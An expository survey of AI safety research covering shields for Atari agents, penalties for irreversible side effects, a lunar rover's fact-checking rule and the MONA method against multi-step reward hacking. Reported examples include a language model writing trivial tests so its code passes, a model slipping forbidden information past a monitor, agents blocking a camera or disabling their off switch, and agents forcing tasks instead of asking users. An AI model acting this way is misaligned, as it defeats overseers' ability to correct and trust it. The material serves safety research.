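Machine-learning researchers use a similar device, called a shield, to block dangerous actions by trained agents. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) describes the classical version, which treats safety as a game between the agent and its environment. In each state, the shield permits every action after which the agent can still stay safe, whatever the environment does. This shield corresponds to the supervisor with full foresight, and designers need a model of the game to build it.

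No such model was available for the games of the Atari 2600, a 1970s console. Researchers had only an emulator, a program that imitates the console. In *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience*, Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues (2021) used the emulator to look a few steps ahead. They first wrote 43 safety properties for about 30 games. Some were general, such as not losing a life. Others applied to a single game, such as not overheating the gun in *Assault*, not stepping out of bounds in *Double Dunk*, or not missing all the pins in *Bowling*. The researchers acknowledged that their choice of properties was highly subjective.

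Seven trained agents were tested on each property in 30 runs, each with a slightly different start. An agent passed only if it never violated the property in any run. The agents passed 72 of the 301 tests. All seven passed on only four properties, and all seven failed on 24. Every agent let the gun overheat in *Assault*, although not firing would always have prevented this.

Agents with higher scores tended to have more safe runs (a correlation of 0.69), but a high score did not ensure safety. The researchers suggest that training for the average score is poorly suited to a requirement the agent must never violate. In many cases, the agent may have served its objective well, and the fault lies in the objective, which left safety out.

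Before each action, the shield simulates the game for up to H steps. It picks the agent's most preferred action that begins at least one safe sequence of that length. If it finds none, it lets the agent take the action it would have taken without the shield. The shield is optimistic because it treats everything after H steps as allowed.

With 18 possible actions, there are nearly 1.9 million sequences of five steps and more than three trillion of ten. The shield avoids checking most of them by starting with the agent's own plan and trying others only if that plan is not safe.

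Giacobbe and colleagues tested the shield with H = 5 on agents trained by two methods, DQN and IQN. With the shield, and without further training, both agents satisfied all the "shallow" properties. A property is shallow if the agent could always have avoided violating it by acting differently within the last ten frames. The shield also helped with some harder properties that the agents had satisfied in most runs without it. But the DQN agent had no safe runs on 26 of the 43 properties, with or without the shield, and the IQN agent had none on 21.

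In *Bowling*, the agent throws the ball hundreds of frames before it misses all the pins. By the time the shield, which looks five steps ahead, can detect the miss, no action can change the ball's course. The shield finds no safe sequence of actions and lets the agent carry on. A window of hundreds of frames would solve the problem in principle, but there would be too many sequences to search them all.

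The shielded agents scored only slightly higher on average than the original ones, so the original agents had little to gain from avoiding violations. The researchers think this may be why training had not removed the violations.

In the tests, the shield could also use the emulator to simulate an action's exact consequences and then return to the original state, which few real systems allow.

### Shields that learn their own model

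*Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (2023) replaces the emulator with a world model, a neural network that learns to predict how the game continues. The shield simulates a limited number of steps in this model, and another trained network predicts the penalty for any violations. If the shield detects a likely violation, a backup policy trained to keep these penalties low takes over from the agent.

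This shield also has safety critics, networks that estimate the costs beyond the end of the simulation. The 2021 shield in effect treated everything past that point as safe. In principle, a critic could learn to predict that a badly aimed ball will miss, so the shield could block the throw without simulating hundreds of frames.

The guarantee is now probabilistic. The paper derives "probably approximately correct" bounds on the chance that the shield predicts a violation accurately. Such bounds limit how far an estimate is likely to be from the truth. For example, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, implies that if a shield runs 738 independent simulations, there is at least a 95% chance that the share ending in a violation is within 5 percentage points of the true probability in the model.

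Running more simulations does not correct an error in the model itself. If the model was built without data on a certain hazard, all 738 simulations may miss it. A trained backup policy may also fail in the unusual situations where the shield needs it, whereas the predictive safety filter could rely on a fallback that was known to work.

These differences affect how an evaluator should judge a violation. If the emulator shield lets the gun overheat when a safe sequence of five steps was available, it has failed to do what its designers promised. If the bowler misses all the pins, the shield has worked as designed, and the evaluator should ask why the designers relied on five steps for a game in which a mistake takes hundreds of frames to show. With a probabilistic guarantee, a single violation may not indicate a fault. If the guarantee allows a violation in 1% of runs, an evaluator should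 expect about ten in a thousand, and would need many runs to tell whether the shield was doing worse.

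## Objectives that avoid irreversible steps

A terminal safe set protects a controller only if someone can specify which states are safe. When nobody knows which consequences will matter, an agent can still favour actions it could undo later. Environmental economists worked out how to value this flexibility in the 1970s, and AI researchers have since tried to build it into agents' objectives.

### The value of waiting

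Suppose the owner of a valley can build a dam there now for a profit of 60, or next year for a profit of 50. Building the dam destroys the valley permanently. If she keeps the valley, it will turn out to be worth 0 or 100, with equal probability.

If she learns nothing during the year, waiting is worth 50, because she will then choose between a profit of 50 and a valley worth 50 on average. She should build now. But if she finds out what the valley is worth before next year's decision, she can build if the answer is 0 and keep the valley if it is 100. Waiting is then worth

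½ × 50 + ½ × 100 = 75,

which beats the 60 from building now.

The quasi-option value is the difference between 75 and 50, which is 25. The economists Arrow and Fisher introduced the idea in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), as did Claude Henry in the same year. The OECD names three conditions for it: uncertainty, an irreversible choice and a chance to learn more. If the owner could remove the dam and restore the valley at no cost, the choice would be reversible, and she could build now and correct any mistake next year.

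Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, explains that the quasi-option value measures what learning adds if the owner preserves the valley. Her overall gain from waiting is smaller, at 75 − 60 = 15, because she gives up building now, which is worth 60. Waiting is not always the right choice. If she learns the answer in time with probability p, waiting is worth 50 + 25p, so she should wait only if p is above 40%.

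This calculation requires a list of what the valley might be worth. The designer of an artificial agent often has no such list, so researchers have instead measured how much the agent could still do after an action, whatever its users turn out to want.

### A box in the corner

Researchers usually test this idea in gridworlds, which are simulated grids where an agent moves one square at a time. In one called Box, the agent gets a reward of 50 for reaching a goal and loses 1 for each move. A box blocks the way. On the shortest path, the agent pushes the box down into a corner and can never get it out again. On a slightly longer path, the agent pushes the box to the right, where it stays movable. An agent that maximises its reward takes the shortest path, since its reward doesn't depend on where the box ends up.

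Penalising the agent when it can no longer return to its starting state does not help in Box, because both paths rule out a return. After pushing the box to the right, the agent can push it back, but it then stands on the other side of the box from where it started. Both paths incur the full penalty, so the agent still takes the shorter one.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, proposed a penalty that depends on how much the agent has lost. If the quickest route from state x to state y takes N steps, the reachability R(x, y) is γᴺ, and if there is no route it is 0. The relative reachability penalty compares the current state s with a baseline state s′:

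d(s, s′) = (1/n) × Σ max(R(s′, x) − R(s, x), 0).

The sum runs over all n states x, so d is the average loss of reachability. The agent maximises its task reward minus β × d, where β is the weight of the penalty.

Suppose there are 100 states and γ = 1. If pushing the box into the corner cuts off 60 states and pushing it right cuts off 10, the penalties before scaling by β are 0.6 and 0.1. If the short path saves two moves and the penalty applies once, the agent takes the longer path when β is above 4. At β = 500, the smaller penalty becomes 50, which cancels the reward of 50 for reaching the goal.

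In the experiments, the agent behaved near-optimally in Box with relative reachability, but with the simple penalty for being unable to return, it pushed the box into the corner every time. However, the researchers chose each β using a hidden score that already counted the side effect, and a designer who had not foreseen the problem would not have such a score.

### Random goals and future tasks

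Attainable utility preservation, from Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measures how an action changes the agent's ability to pursue other goals. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary rewards. For each one, Qᵢ(s, a) is the highest discounted return the agent could get from that reward after taking action a in state s. With ∅ standing for doing nothing, the penalty is

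Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅),

which the agent multiplies by a weight λ and subtracts from its task reward. Suppose there are two auxiliary rewards, worth 8 and 12 if the agent does nothing. If pushing the box into the corner changes these to 0 and 11, the penalty is (8 + 1) / 20 = 0.45.

The auxiliary rewards need not include the goal that matters. Turner and colleagues generated them at random, normally 30 at a time, and found that five were enough in Box. They explain that an agent able to achieve one goal tends to be able to achieve others. For instance, a broken machine cannot make any kind of part.

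They tested the method in five gridworlds, each designed to expose a different mistake. The full version passed all five, relative reachability in its original form passed three, and a standard learning agent passed two. The penalty weight λ still had to be chosen carefully. Reaching the goal ended the run and reduced every auxiliary return to zero, so the penalty equalled λ. With a task reward of 1 and λ above 1, the agent never finished its task.

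Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, began from a reason for caring about side effects at all: people may want the agent to do something else afterwards in the same place. Their agent gets a bonus for staying able to perform a possible future task,

β × D × Σ Fᵢ γ^Nᵢ(s),

where Fᵢ is the probability of future task i and Nᵢ(s) is the number of steps needed to complete it from state s. D is 1 when the current task ends and 1 − γ before then. Each future task is to reach some state, and all states are equally likely. A bonus for being able to return to the start is the special case with only one possible future task.

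The full method also runs a default policy, such as doing nothing, from the start of the task, and uses the state it reaches as the baseline s′. It then replaces Nᵢ(s) with the larger of Nᵢ(s) and Nᵢ(s′). If a future task takes four steps from the agent's state and six from the baseline, the bonus is calculated as if it took six. The agent therefore gains nothing by making a future task easier than it would have been by default. Krakovna and colleagues prove that in a deterministic environment, no policy earns a larger total bonus than the default, so the bonus alone never gives the agent a reason to interfere.

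They compared several versions in five gridworlds. In Sushi, a conveyor belt carries a dish to a customer, and the agent should leave the dish alone. In the two Sokoban worlds, based on a box-pushing puzzle, coins disappear when the agent collects them, so every solution involves irreversible steps. The table gives the average number of unwanted effects per run.

| Objective | Sushi | Vase | Box | Sokoban, two boxes | Sokoban, three boxes |
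|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Bonus for being able to return | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Out of memory |
| Future tasks with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Out of memory |
| Same, estimated by a neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The researchers set β to the highest value that still let the agent do its task, so they did not need to score the side effects in advance. The network removed about two-thirds of the side effects in the largest world. This is encouraging but far from a guarantee, and the worlds are also tiny and built to isolate particular mistakes.

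### Which baseline?

The baseline determines which changes count as the agent's doing. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent has a reason to stop any change. In the 2018 experiments, agents that used this baseline with either relative reachability or attainable utility took the sushi dish off the belt, because the starting state could not be restored once a customer ate the sushi.

Comparing the current state with the state that would have resulted if the agent had never acted avoids this problem but creates another. Suppose an agent's task is to rescue a vase from a conveyor belt before it falls off the end and breaks. In the baseline state the vase is broken, so the agent receives a penalty for as long as the vase survives. In several versions, the agent took the vase off the belt, collected its reward, and then put the vase back to break, which researchers call offsetting.

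Turner and colleagues therefore compare each action with doing nothing at that step only. The agent is penalized for the rescue once, so it gains nothing by undoing it. But this baseline can miss delayed effects. If the agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still intact one step later. By the time it hits the ground, doing nothing would no longer save it, so the agent receives no penalty.

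Simulating what happens if the agent does nothing more can catch the falling vase, but Krakovna and colleagues found in 2020 that this isn't always enough. In their example, an agent must go to a shop, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase in the house. The agent receives a penalty when it opens the door, because the simulation predicts the broken vase. The penalty is the same whether or not the agent then closes the door, because once it is outside, doing nothing would lead to a broken vase anyway. The agent therefore has no reason to close the door. Krakovna and colleagues recommend using the baseline in which the agent never acted.

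That recommendation brings back the risk of offsetting. Closing the door and putting the rescued vase back on the belt both undo an effect of the agent's earlier action, but people want the agent to do only the first. One reply is to penalise only permanent losses. Rescuing the vase then incurs no penalty, because the agent can put it back, so the agent has nothing to offset. It should still close the door, since a broken vase is a permanent loss.

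In another test, however, agents penalised only for losing options disabled their own off switch, because staying on gave them more options than the baseline did. Attainable utility preservation discourages this by penalising gains as well as losses, but it also discourages some improvements. None of the versions in these papers handles every example well.

Doing nothing can also be a poor baseline. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a driver who does nothing on a winding road will crash. Spilling coffee in the car counts as no loss when compared with that crash. Following the road would be a better baseline, but the designer then needs to know what sensible behaviour looks like for each task.

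### The foresight inside the penalty

To measure lost options, the agent must predict what it could have done later. Turner and colleagues show how a short prediction can go wrong in a gridworld where the agent is switched off after two steps unless it disables the switch. Suppose one auxiliary reward gives 1 for every step the agent stays on, and γ = 0.996. Disabling the switch now has a value of 1 / (1 − γ) = 250, and doing nothing now has a value of 249, because the agent could still disable the switch on the next step. The penalty before scaling is only 1. If the agent compared disabling the switch with being shut down, the penalty would be 250.

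The full version solves this by simulating inaction up to the ninth step with a perfect model. The penalty can still miss a loss that appears only after that step, just as a chess program can miss a loss beyond its search depth. In 2018, Krakovna and colleagues avoided a fixed cutoff by adding up the differences over all later steps, with less weight on distant ones, but their method also requires a model that predicts those steps correctly.

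An agent may not know what its options are, either. In the 2018 experiments, the program treated one state as unreachable from another until the agent had found a route between them. An agent that had never discovered a use for a tool would therefore receive no penalty for destroying it. Exploring more would help, but in a world with traps the agent may lose an option by testing whether an action is reversible.

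These objectives reduce the foresight people need. A designer must predict what the agent will be able to do, but not which of those abilities anyone will want. The estimates can be rough, as the five random goals and the neural network showed. An agent that has learned reasonable estimates can also avoid a trap without planning all the way to the harm.

Another objection is that the agent may preserve the wrong party's options. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) notes that attainable utility preservation and the future-tasks method protect the agent's own options. A robot that locks a kitchen and keeps the key retains nearly all of its own options, but the cook can no longer get in. The paper proposes instead to rule out actions that harm the person the agent serves, and to let the agent pursue its objective using only the remaining actions. This again requires the designer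 to define harm.

### From gridworlds to language-model agents

Side effects are a practical problem for agents that use computers. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long computer tasks, checked for them in some of its tasks. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 made real progress on the tasks but often caused harm. When they got stuck, they tended to force the task to completion instead of stopping to ask the user.

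Some recent work rates agents' actions by how easily someone can undo them. *Revisable by Design* (2026) separates an agent's own notes, which it can always discard, from its effects on the outside world. It sorts actions into classes, from those that change nothing outside to those that nobody can reasonably reverse. *POLAR* (2026) instead gives each action a graded reversibility score, based on an explicit map of how the things involved relate to one another. This avoids estimating what the agent could do from every possible state, but it depends on correct descriptions of the tools.

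Others have kept the penalty but changed what it measures. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) compares each action with doing nothing at that step, as Turner and colleagues did, but penalises only harmful changes. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) penalises the rate of harm compared with a reference action, which the designer can choose or take from an existing policy. In medicine, the reference action might be a less invasive treatment than surgery. The designer still has to choose a baseline, although an established treatment is easier to justify as a default than doing nothing.

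In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) replace the auxiliary returns with scores from any set of overseers and raise or lower the penalty's weight after each observed outcome. They prove that this keeps the long-run rate of bad outcomes below a chosen target, which attainable utility preservation does not guarantee. But the weight rises only after a bad outcome, so this adjustment is of limited use if the first failure is irreversible and severe.

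### Checking the facts before an irreversible step

An agent can also plan freely and face a stricter test only before an irreversible action. Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics*, designed such a test for a rover that maintains an unstaffed base near the Moon's south pole. A language model proposes the rover's actions, and a separate program, the executor, decides whether to carry them out.

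In one mission, a module in a power unit has failed. The inventory lists a spare, but it doesn't work. The only good modules are in units that are still running, and removing one permanently damages its connector, so the rover needs approval from Earth. Approval takes about five minutes, and Earth will soon drop below the horizon. The other irreversible action is handing over cargo, because the item locks into place.

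The executor keeps a list of facts and marks each as true, false or undecided. Only trusted starting information and physical measurements can settle a fact. The inventory and the language model's claims cannot. Each action has preconditions, such as "the destination is empty" or "Earth has approved the removal", and the executor applies a different rule to each kind of action:

- It allows a reversible action unless it knows that a precondition is false.
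- It allows an irreversible action only if it knows that every precondition is true.

If it is unknown whether a precondition of an irreversible action holds, the rover's executor finds the measurements that would determine this in time using the fewest resources. If no such measurements exist, the rover stops.

The safety theorem assumes that the starting information is true, that actions change only what their descriptions list, and that measuring changes nothing. It allows some conditions, such as a unit's temperature, to change by themselves, but not between the last reading and the action. It also assumes that every conclusive measurement is correct. If a measurement is inconclusive, the fact being measured becomes undecided.

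Under these assumptions, Huang and colleagues prove that the rover never carries out an irreversible action with a false precondition, no matter what the language model proposes or how wrong the inventory is. The facts marked true or false are correct at the start. They stay correct because each measurement either records the truth or leaves a fact undecided, and because before each action the executor rereads the conditions that can change by themselves. The rover carries out an irreversible action only if all its preconditions are marked true.

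All the tests were simulated. In 21,000 simplified trials with correct measurements, a search program replaced the language model, and the researchers added faulty plans and false inventory entries. The rover took no irreversible action with a false precondition. Under a more permissive rule, which allowed any action unless one of its preconditions was known to be false, the rover took such an action in about 7% of trials.

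The researchers then ran the language model with a detailed simulation of the rover. In 58 runs, the model proposed an irreversible action with an undecided precondition 19 times, and the researchers inserted four more such proposals. The executor withheld all 23 until it had the evidence. In 36 runs under the permissive rule, the rover carried out all 21 such proposals, eight of which had a false precondition. Six of those eight put cargo on a stand that was already occupied.

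To test the assumption about measurements, the researchers introduced errors into some of them. With error rates of up to 2%, there were still no hazardous actions in 5,000 trials. At 5% there were two in 1,000 trials, and at 10% there were four. The error rate in the detailed simulation was 0.72%. The errors in these trials were independent, so the results provide little evidence about cases where a shadow misleads several cameras at once.

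Missions take longer under the researchers' rule. Over the nine harder missions, the median run took 991 seconds, compared with 801 under the permissive rule. Some of the delay comes from the language model's poor foresight. In one delivery, the rover needed an empty gripper to read a label, which takes 5.7 seconds, but the model had already had it pick up the cargo. Putting the cargo back, reading the label and picking the cargo up again took about eight minutes. A rule that required proof before every action, reversible or not, was slower still. Its runs took a median of 1.50 times as long as the fastest successful run on the same mission, compared with 1.10 times under the researchers' rule.

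The guarantee covers only the actions that the designers listed as irreversible. They listed picking and placing as reversible, which they are when they succeed. But the rover sometimes dropped items and could not pick them up off the ground, which ended the mission in five of the 58 runs. The theorem also proves only that an irreversible action's stated preconditions hold, not that the action is wise. The rule also doesn't account for the harm that waiting can do, which the valley's owner did consider. It stops the rover if approval cannot arrive in time, even if losing a connector would matter less than losing power.

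Within those limits, the rule makes it easy to judge the rover by what it knew when it acted. In a further 28,000 simplified trials, Earth refused about half the requests to remove a module. Under the permissive rule, the rover removed the module before the reply arrived in all but one trial. Earth would have approved roughly half of these removals, so an evaluator who looked only at the outcome would find nothing wrong with them. But the rover had the same evidence each time, so an evaluator who judged it on that evidence would mark every early removal as a fault.

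## Training on short-term reward plus an overseer's forecast

Engineers usually give a planner a short horizon because a longer one would need more computation or a better model. Some AI researchers limit an agent's foresight on purpose, because an agent that gains nothing from what happens many steps later has no reason to prepare a deception that would benefit it only then. But it also has no reason to do useful groundwork, so someone else has to supply the foresight.

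### Approval-directed agents and short horizons

In 2014 the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed approval-directed agents. Such an agent estimates how highly an overseer would rate each possible action if the overseer considered it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. It doesn't need to be given a goal that covers the distant future. The overseer's judgement limits the quality of the agent's decisions. In chess, for example, the agent would play the moves that the overseer thinks are good, even if it could find better ones.

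The overseer also has to choose a suitable rating scale. Suppose the agent can take a detour or drive over a bridge that it thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing, and it expects the overseer to know whether the bridge will collapse. If the overseer rates the best action 1 and every other action 0, driving over the bridge has an expected rating of 0.99 and taking the detour 0.01, so the agent drives over the bridge. To prevent this, the overseer must rate driving onto a bridge that will collapse far lower than taking an unnecessary detour.

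Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, limits the agent's planning directly. His short-time-horizon agent runs indefinitely, but at each step it plans only N steps ahead and ignores everything after that. He sees three safety benefits. The agent will never work on new capabilities that would benefit it only after N steps, which makes its actions easier to oversee. Errors in how its reward function values far-future events have no immediate effect on safety. And if people ever had to fight the agent, they could exploit its short planning horizon, much as Friedel exploited that of the chess computers of 1983.

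The second benefit is limited, because a short horizon keeps the agent from acting on the error but doesn't correct it. It also keeps the agent from acting on the parts of the reward that are right about the far future. If an agent plans ten days ahead, even a large penalty for poisoned groundwater in fifty years will not stop it from dumping chemicals today, so someone else has to foresee that harm. The designer must also choose N, and *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*, an online essay about short-sighted agents, objects that nobody knows how to do this.

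### The MONA objective

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) combines a short horizon with an overseer's approval. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The method applies to reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts an agent so that actions that led to more reward become more likely.

Ordinary reinforcement learning credits each action with the whole return that follows it, meaning the immediate reward plus all later rewards, discounted. MONA credits the action with only two numbers:

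rᴵ + rᴬ

The first, rᴵ, is the immediate reward. The second, rᴬ, is the approval reward, which an overseer sets by forecasting how useful the action will be. In practice, the training program splits each run into single steps, adds the approval reward to each step's immediate reward, and trains on each step as if it were a complete run.

This is one-step planning with an end-of-horizon estimate, except that the estimate comes from the overseer. In the two-door example, an overseer who scores the corridor at only 2 teaches the agent to go left, even if the agent could work out that the corridor leads to a reward of 10. Farquhar and colleagues intend this, because they want the agent to learn only long-term plans whose value the overseer can understand.

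This method limits how many later rewards count in training (the optimization horizon), but not how far ahead the trained agent can think.

Good approval can make up for the short horizon. If approval equals the long-run value of the next state under the best policy, MONA produces the best policy, as the Bellman equation implies. If approval instead equals the long-run value of the next state when a human expert takes over, the agent does at least as well as the expert from every state. At each step, it chooses the best action on the assumption that the expert will do the rest, so it can outperform an agent that only imitates the expert.

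Both results measure success by the reward the designer wrote down. If that reward has a flaw, training on a perfect forecast of it would teach the agent to exploit the flaw. The overseer therefore has to forecast progress towards what people want, not just the reward the agent will get.

### Single-step and multi-step reward hacking

Reward hacking means getting a high reward in a way the designer would not want. Farquhar and colleagues distinguish two kinds. In single-step reward hacking, one undesired action earns a high reward, as when a chatbot tells a user what they want to hear. In multi-step reward hacking, the agent gets a high total reward from an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps. For example, an agent might disable a sensor and later exploit the fact that it is off.

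A step ends when the agent receives a reward or a response from its environment. Multi-step hacks are often harder to detect because early steps can undermine the evaluation of later ones or lead to situations that no overseer has seen. MONA is designed to remove the incentive for multi-step hacks, so that the overseer only has the easier problem of judging single steps.

Farquhar and colleagues state this as a theorem about incentives, using a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. An agent has an incentive to control a state or reward if a path of arrows leads from its action, through that state or reward, to something that training counts in the action's favour.

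In ordinary training, an action affects the next state and, through it, every later state in the run. Each state affects a reward that counts, so the agent has an incentive to control all later states and rewards. Under MONA, only the immediate reward and the approval count, so the agent has an incentive to control only these two and the state directly after its action.

The theorem does not remove the agent's incentive to mislead the overseer about whether an action is useful. It also does not rule out multi-step hacks. The first step of a hack might earn a high immediate reward for some other reason, and the agent could then exploit the position it had reached by accident. Farquhar and colleagues think this is much less dangerous than training that searches for such hacks.

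### A programmer that writes its own tests

The first experiment used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, and 1,149 short programming problems, 649 of them for training. For each problem, the model first wrote ten tests, each with an input and the correct output, and then wrote a program. The reward for the program was the share of those tests it passed, minus 0.002 for every character of code.

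A fixed copy of the same model scored the tests from 0 to 1. It checked whether each test was valid and correct, but not whether the tests covered the whole problem. This score served as approval and had a tenth the weight of the reward for the program. Ordinary training and MONA used the same rewards, but ordinary training also credited the tests with the reward that the program later earned.

Suppose a careful set of tests and a trivial one both get a perfect score of 1, which counts as 0.1 after weighting. If the program then earns 0.5 with the careful tests and 0.9 with the trivial ones, ordinary training credits the test-writing step with 0.6 for the careful tests and 1.0 for the trivial ones, so the model learns to write trivial tests. MONA credits that step with 0.1 in both cases.

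Farquhar and colleagues ran each method ten times. After about 500 training steps, the ordinarily trained model showed strong reward hacking. When asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using the already sorted list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and a program that returned the list unchanged. Later in training, it settled on repeating one test and writing a program that always gave the same answer. The MONA model sorted the list. It earned less training reward, but its programs did better on a separate set of high-quality tests.

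MONA's test score gave no credit for coverage, so the score doesn't explain why the model wrote varied tests. The model probably learned to do so in earlier training, and MONA didn't discourage it. But MONA would have done little to teach a model to write varied tests if it didn't already do so.

The setup was also artificial because the researchers told Gemini that it was a bad programmer and should write incorrect solutions. Gemini could already solve most such problems, and the instruction gave training something to improve. The researchers think it affected learning in subtle ways. Without the instruction, ordinary training still led to the hack, while MONA taught the model nothing new.

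In a second two-step task, on loan applications, ordinary training taught the model to pass forbidden information to its own later step without alerting a monitor, but MONA did not. The researchers also had two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, expecting ordinary training to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried this but settled on competitive bidding under both methods, so the task could not show whether MONA prevents collusion.

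### The blocked camera

Camera Dropbox is a gridworld, usually four squares by four, with two boxes and a hole in one corner. The agent gets 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 for each move. The designer wants it to push in only one box, so a camera monitors the hole and ends the run when it detects a box going in. If the agent first blocks the camera's view with one box, it can get both boxes into the hole.

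Suppose pushing in one box takes 5 moves, and blocking the camera and pushing in both takes 12. The intended strategy earns 1 − 0.05 = 0.95 and the hack earns 2 − 0.12 = 1.88, so an agent that counts all later rewards learns the hack.

For MONA, the researchers computed approval from a policy that does the task as intended. After a good first move, the intended strategy needs four more moves, so approval is 0.96, and subtracting the 0.01 penalty for the move gives 0.95. If the agent instead pushes towards the camera and is left six moves from finishing the task properly, it gets 0.94 − 0.01 = 0.93. The agent therefore chooses the good move, although the overseer has not forbidden it to block the camera.

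The researchers then varied the optimization horizon from one step, which is MONA, to 50, the maximum length of a run. For horizons in between, they trained the agent on a fixed number of later rewards plus approval for the state it then reaches. They also added random errors to the approval.

With accurate approval, the agent did the task as intended at a horizon of one step and became more likely to hack as the horizon grew. When the approval had larger errors, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all, but the researchers could still find a horizon at which it performed well without hacking. With no approval, the agent also needed a longer horizon, but it avoided hacking better than an agent with very inaccurate approval (errors with a standard deviation of 0.9, almost as much as the reward for a box).

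In a modified world with four boxes, blocking the camera required one, two or three of them. The more boxes it required, the longer the horizon could be before the agent started to hack. To use this to choose a horizon, a designer would need to know how many steps the easiest hack takes. Farquhar and colleagues say that designers will not know this in practice and will have to estimate it cautiously.

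A longer horizon can also lower the reward, as deeper search can in games. In another example from the paper, an agent earns 91 with a one-step horizon and −91 with a two-step horizon.

These experiments computed the best policy exactly. The researchers also trained neural networks with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method, and found the same difference between ordinary training and MONA. In one test, they started with a network that always blocked the camera, and training with MONA made it stop. This is evidence that MONA changes the agent's incentives and doesn't merely keep it from discovering the hack.

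### Why approval must not depend on outcomes

The overseer should judge an action without waiting to see what it leads to. If approval depended on later states, the agent would again have an incentive to control them. If the overseer watched the whole run and used the run's final reward as approval, MONA would be the same as ordinary training.

Farquhar and colleagues tested a less extreme version in the loan task. They passed each of the agent's summaries to a frozen model (a copy that training no longer changed), which made the loan decision, and they used the reward for that decision as approval. The agent could no longer coordinate with its own later step, but reward hacking returned because the agent quickly learned to slant the tone of its summaries so that the frozen model acted on the forbidden information.

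They rank six ways of setting approval, roughly from the safest to the least safe.

| How the overseer sets approval | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Predicts how they would finish the task themselves, and judges whether the action helps | The overseer must be able to carry out the whole plan |
| Predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues | The agent may mislead the overseer |
| Asks a better forecaster, such as a prediction market | The forecaster may expect a high reward without revealing that it comes from a hack |
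| Finishes the task themselves, in a simulator or for real, and uses the result | The agent may steer the overseer into completing a hack |
| Lets the agent finish the task in a simulator and judges the result | This prevents only hacks that depend on details missing from the simulator |
| Lets the agent finish the task for real and uses the final reward | This is ordinary training |

They expect the second method to be right in many cases, and their main experiments used approval of this kind. They prefer it to feedback based on simulated outcomes, which the next section covers. The overseer can put a lot of work into a forecast, even commissioning a research project, because the forecasting can be done before or between rounds of training. The agent can also explain its action first, although this gives it more opportunity to mislead the overseer in a single step.

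Approval reward is ex ante, so an action that the overseer approves on good grounds keeps its reward even if it turns out badly. An evaluator who later investigates the harm should therefore examine the forecast before blaming the agent for following it.

### Replacing the exact forecast with a learned one

In Camera Dropbox, the researchers could compute approval from a perfect solution. A real overseer has no such solution, so the method's usefulness depends on how well it works with an imperfect forecast. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, a preprint by Heath (2026), begins to test this.

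Heath first analysed the data that Farquhar and colleagues had released from their neural-network experiment. After ordinary training, the agent hacked in 91.5% of runs and behaved as intended in 7.7%. After MONA training with exact approval, it hacked in 0.0% and behaved as intended in 99.9%. This analysis confirmed what the original data contain but did not involve a new training run.

Heath then replaced the exact approval with a learned overseer made of two simple statistical models. One estimated the probability that an action was part of intended behaviour, and the other the probability that it was part of a hack. The reward was the difference between the two estimates. In the best run, with a horizon of one step, the agent never hacked, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time and did neither the rest of the time.

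Heath acknowledges that the absence of hacking may only reflect too little training. An agent that has barely learned to push a box into a hole has little chance of learning a trick with two boxes. The new runs lasted between 768 and 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and most settings had only one run. Longer training might make the agent competent, or it might bring back the hack.

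The learned overseer also relied on training examples that identified hacking. MONA's main potential benefit is preventing hacks that nobody can recognise, so a stronger test would train the overseer without such examples. It would also use other environments, since Heath used only Camera Dropbox.

### Objections and replies

MONA gives up some good strategies along with the bad ones. In 2016, AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol with the help of Move 37, which experts at first took for a blunder. An overseer would have given the move little approval, so Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA would probably not have learned it. They reply that Go has an exact definition of winning. Where the reward may be wrong, a strategy that nobody understands could be brilliant or a hack, and people may be unable to tell which. Farquhar and colleagues are willing to lose some measured performance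 to avoid that uncertainty.

MONA does not prevent single-step hacks. In the coding task, the model could still write a program that recognises the ten test inputs and returns the stored answers. Farquhar and colleagues recommend making each step no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately, and combining MONA with other methods that help people judge single actions. Following this advice becomes harder as agents improve, because a very capable agent might do serious damage in one short step. The researchers say they do not know how small the steps would have to be.

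A deeper objection is that short-sighted training may not produce a short-sighted agent. *Open Problems with Myopia*, another online essay, describes the hope that an agent imitating a person and caring only about the present step would never give him a simple plan now just to make him easier to imitate later. But *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* cites work by Krueger and colleagues showing that immediate rewards and a discount factor of zero do not remove every incentive to influence the future.

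Richard Ngo questioned the value of myopic training in 2020. Farquhar and colleagues describe his concern as the danger that a model learns to optimise within its own reasoning, and they agree that MONA cannot rule this out. Language models learn to predict one word or word fragment at a time, yet they write coherent paragraphs. If developers give a model a lasting character with its own aims, it might carry out multi-step hacks that its training never rewarded.

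They reply that MONA at least does not encourage such plans. A hack that the overseer doesn't understand brings no extra approval, and it usually takes effort. MONA can also remove an existing habit when training includes situations where the agent would act on it, as it did with the network that stopped blocking the camera. That result is weak evidence about a language model whose aims show only in rare situations, because those situations may never arise in training, leaving the aims unchanged.

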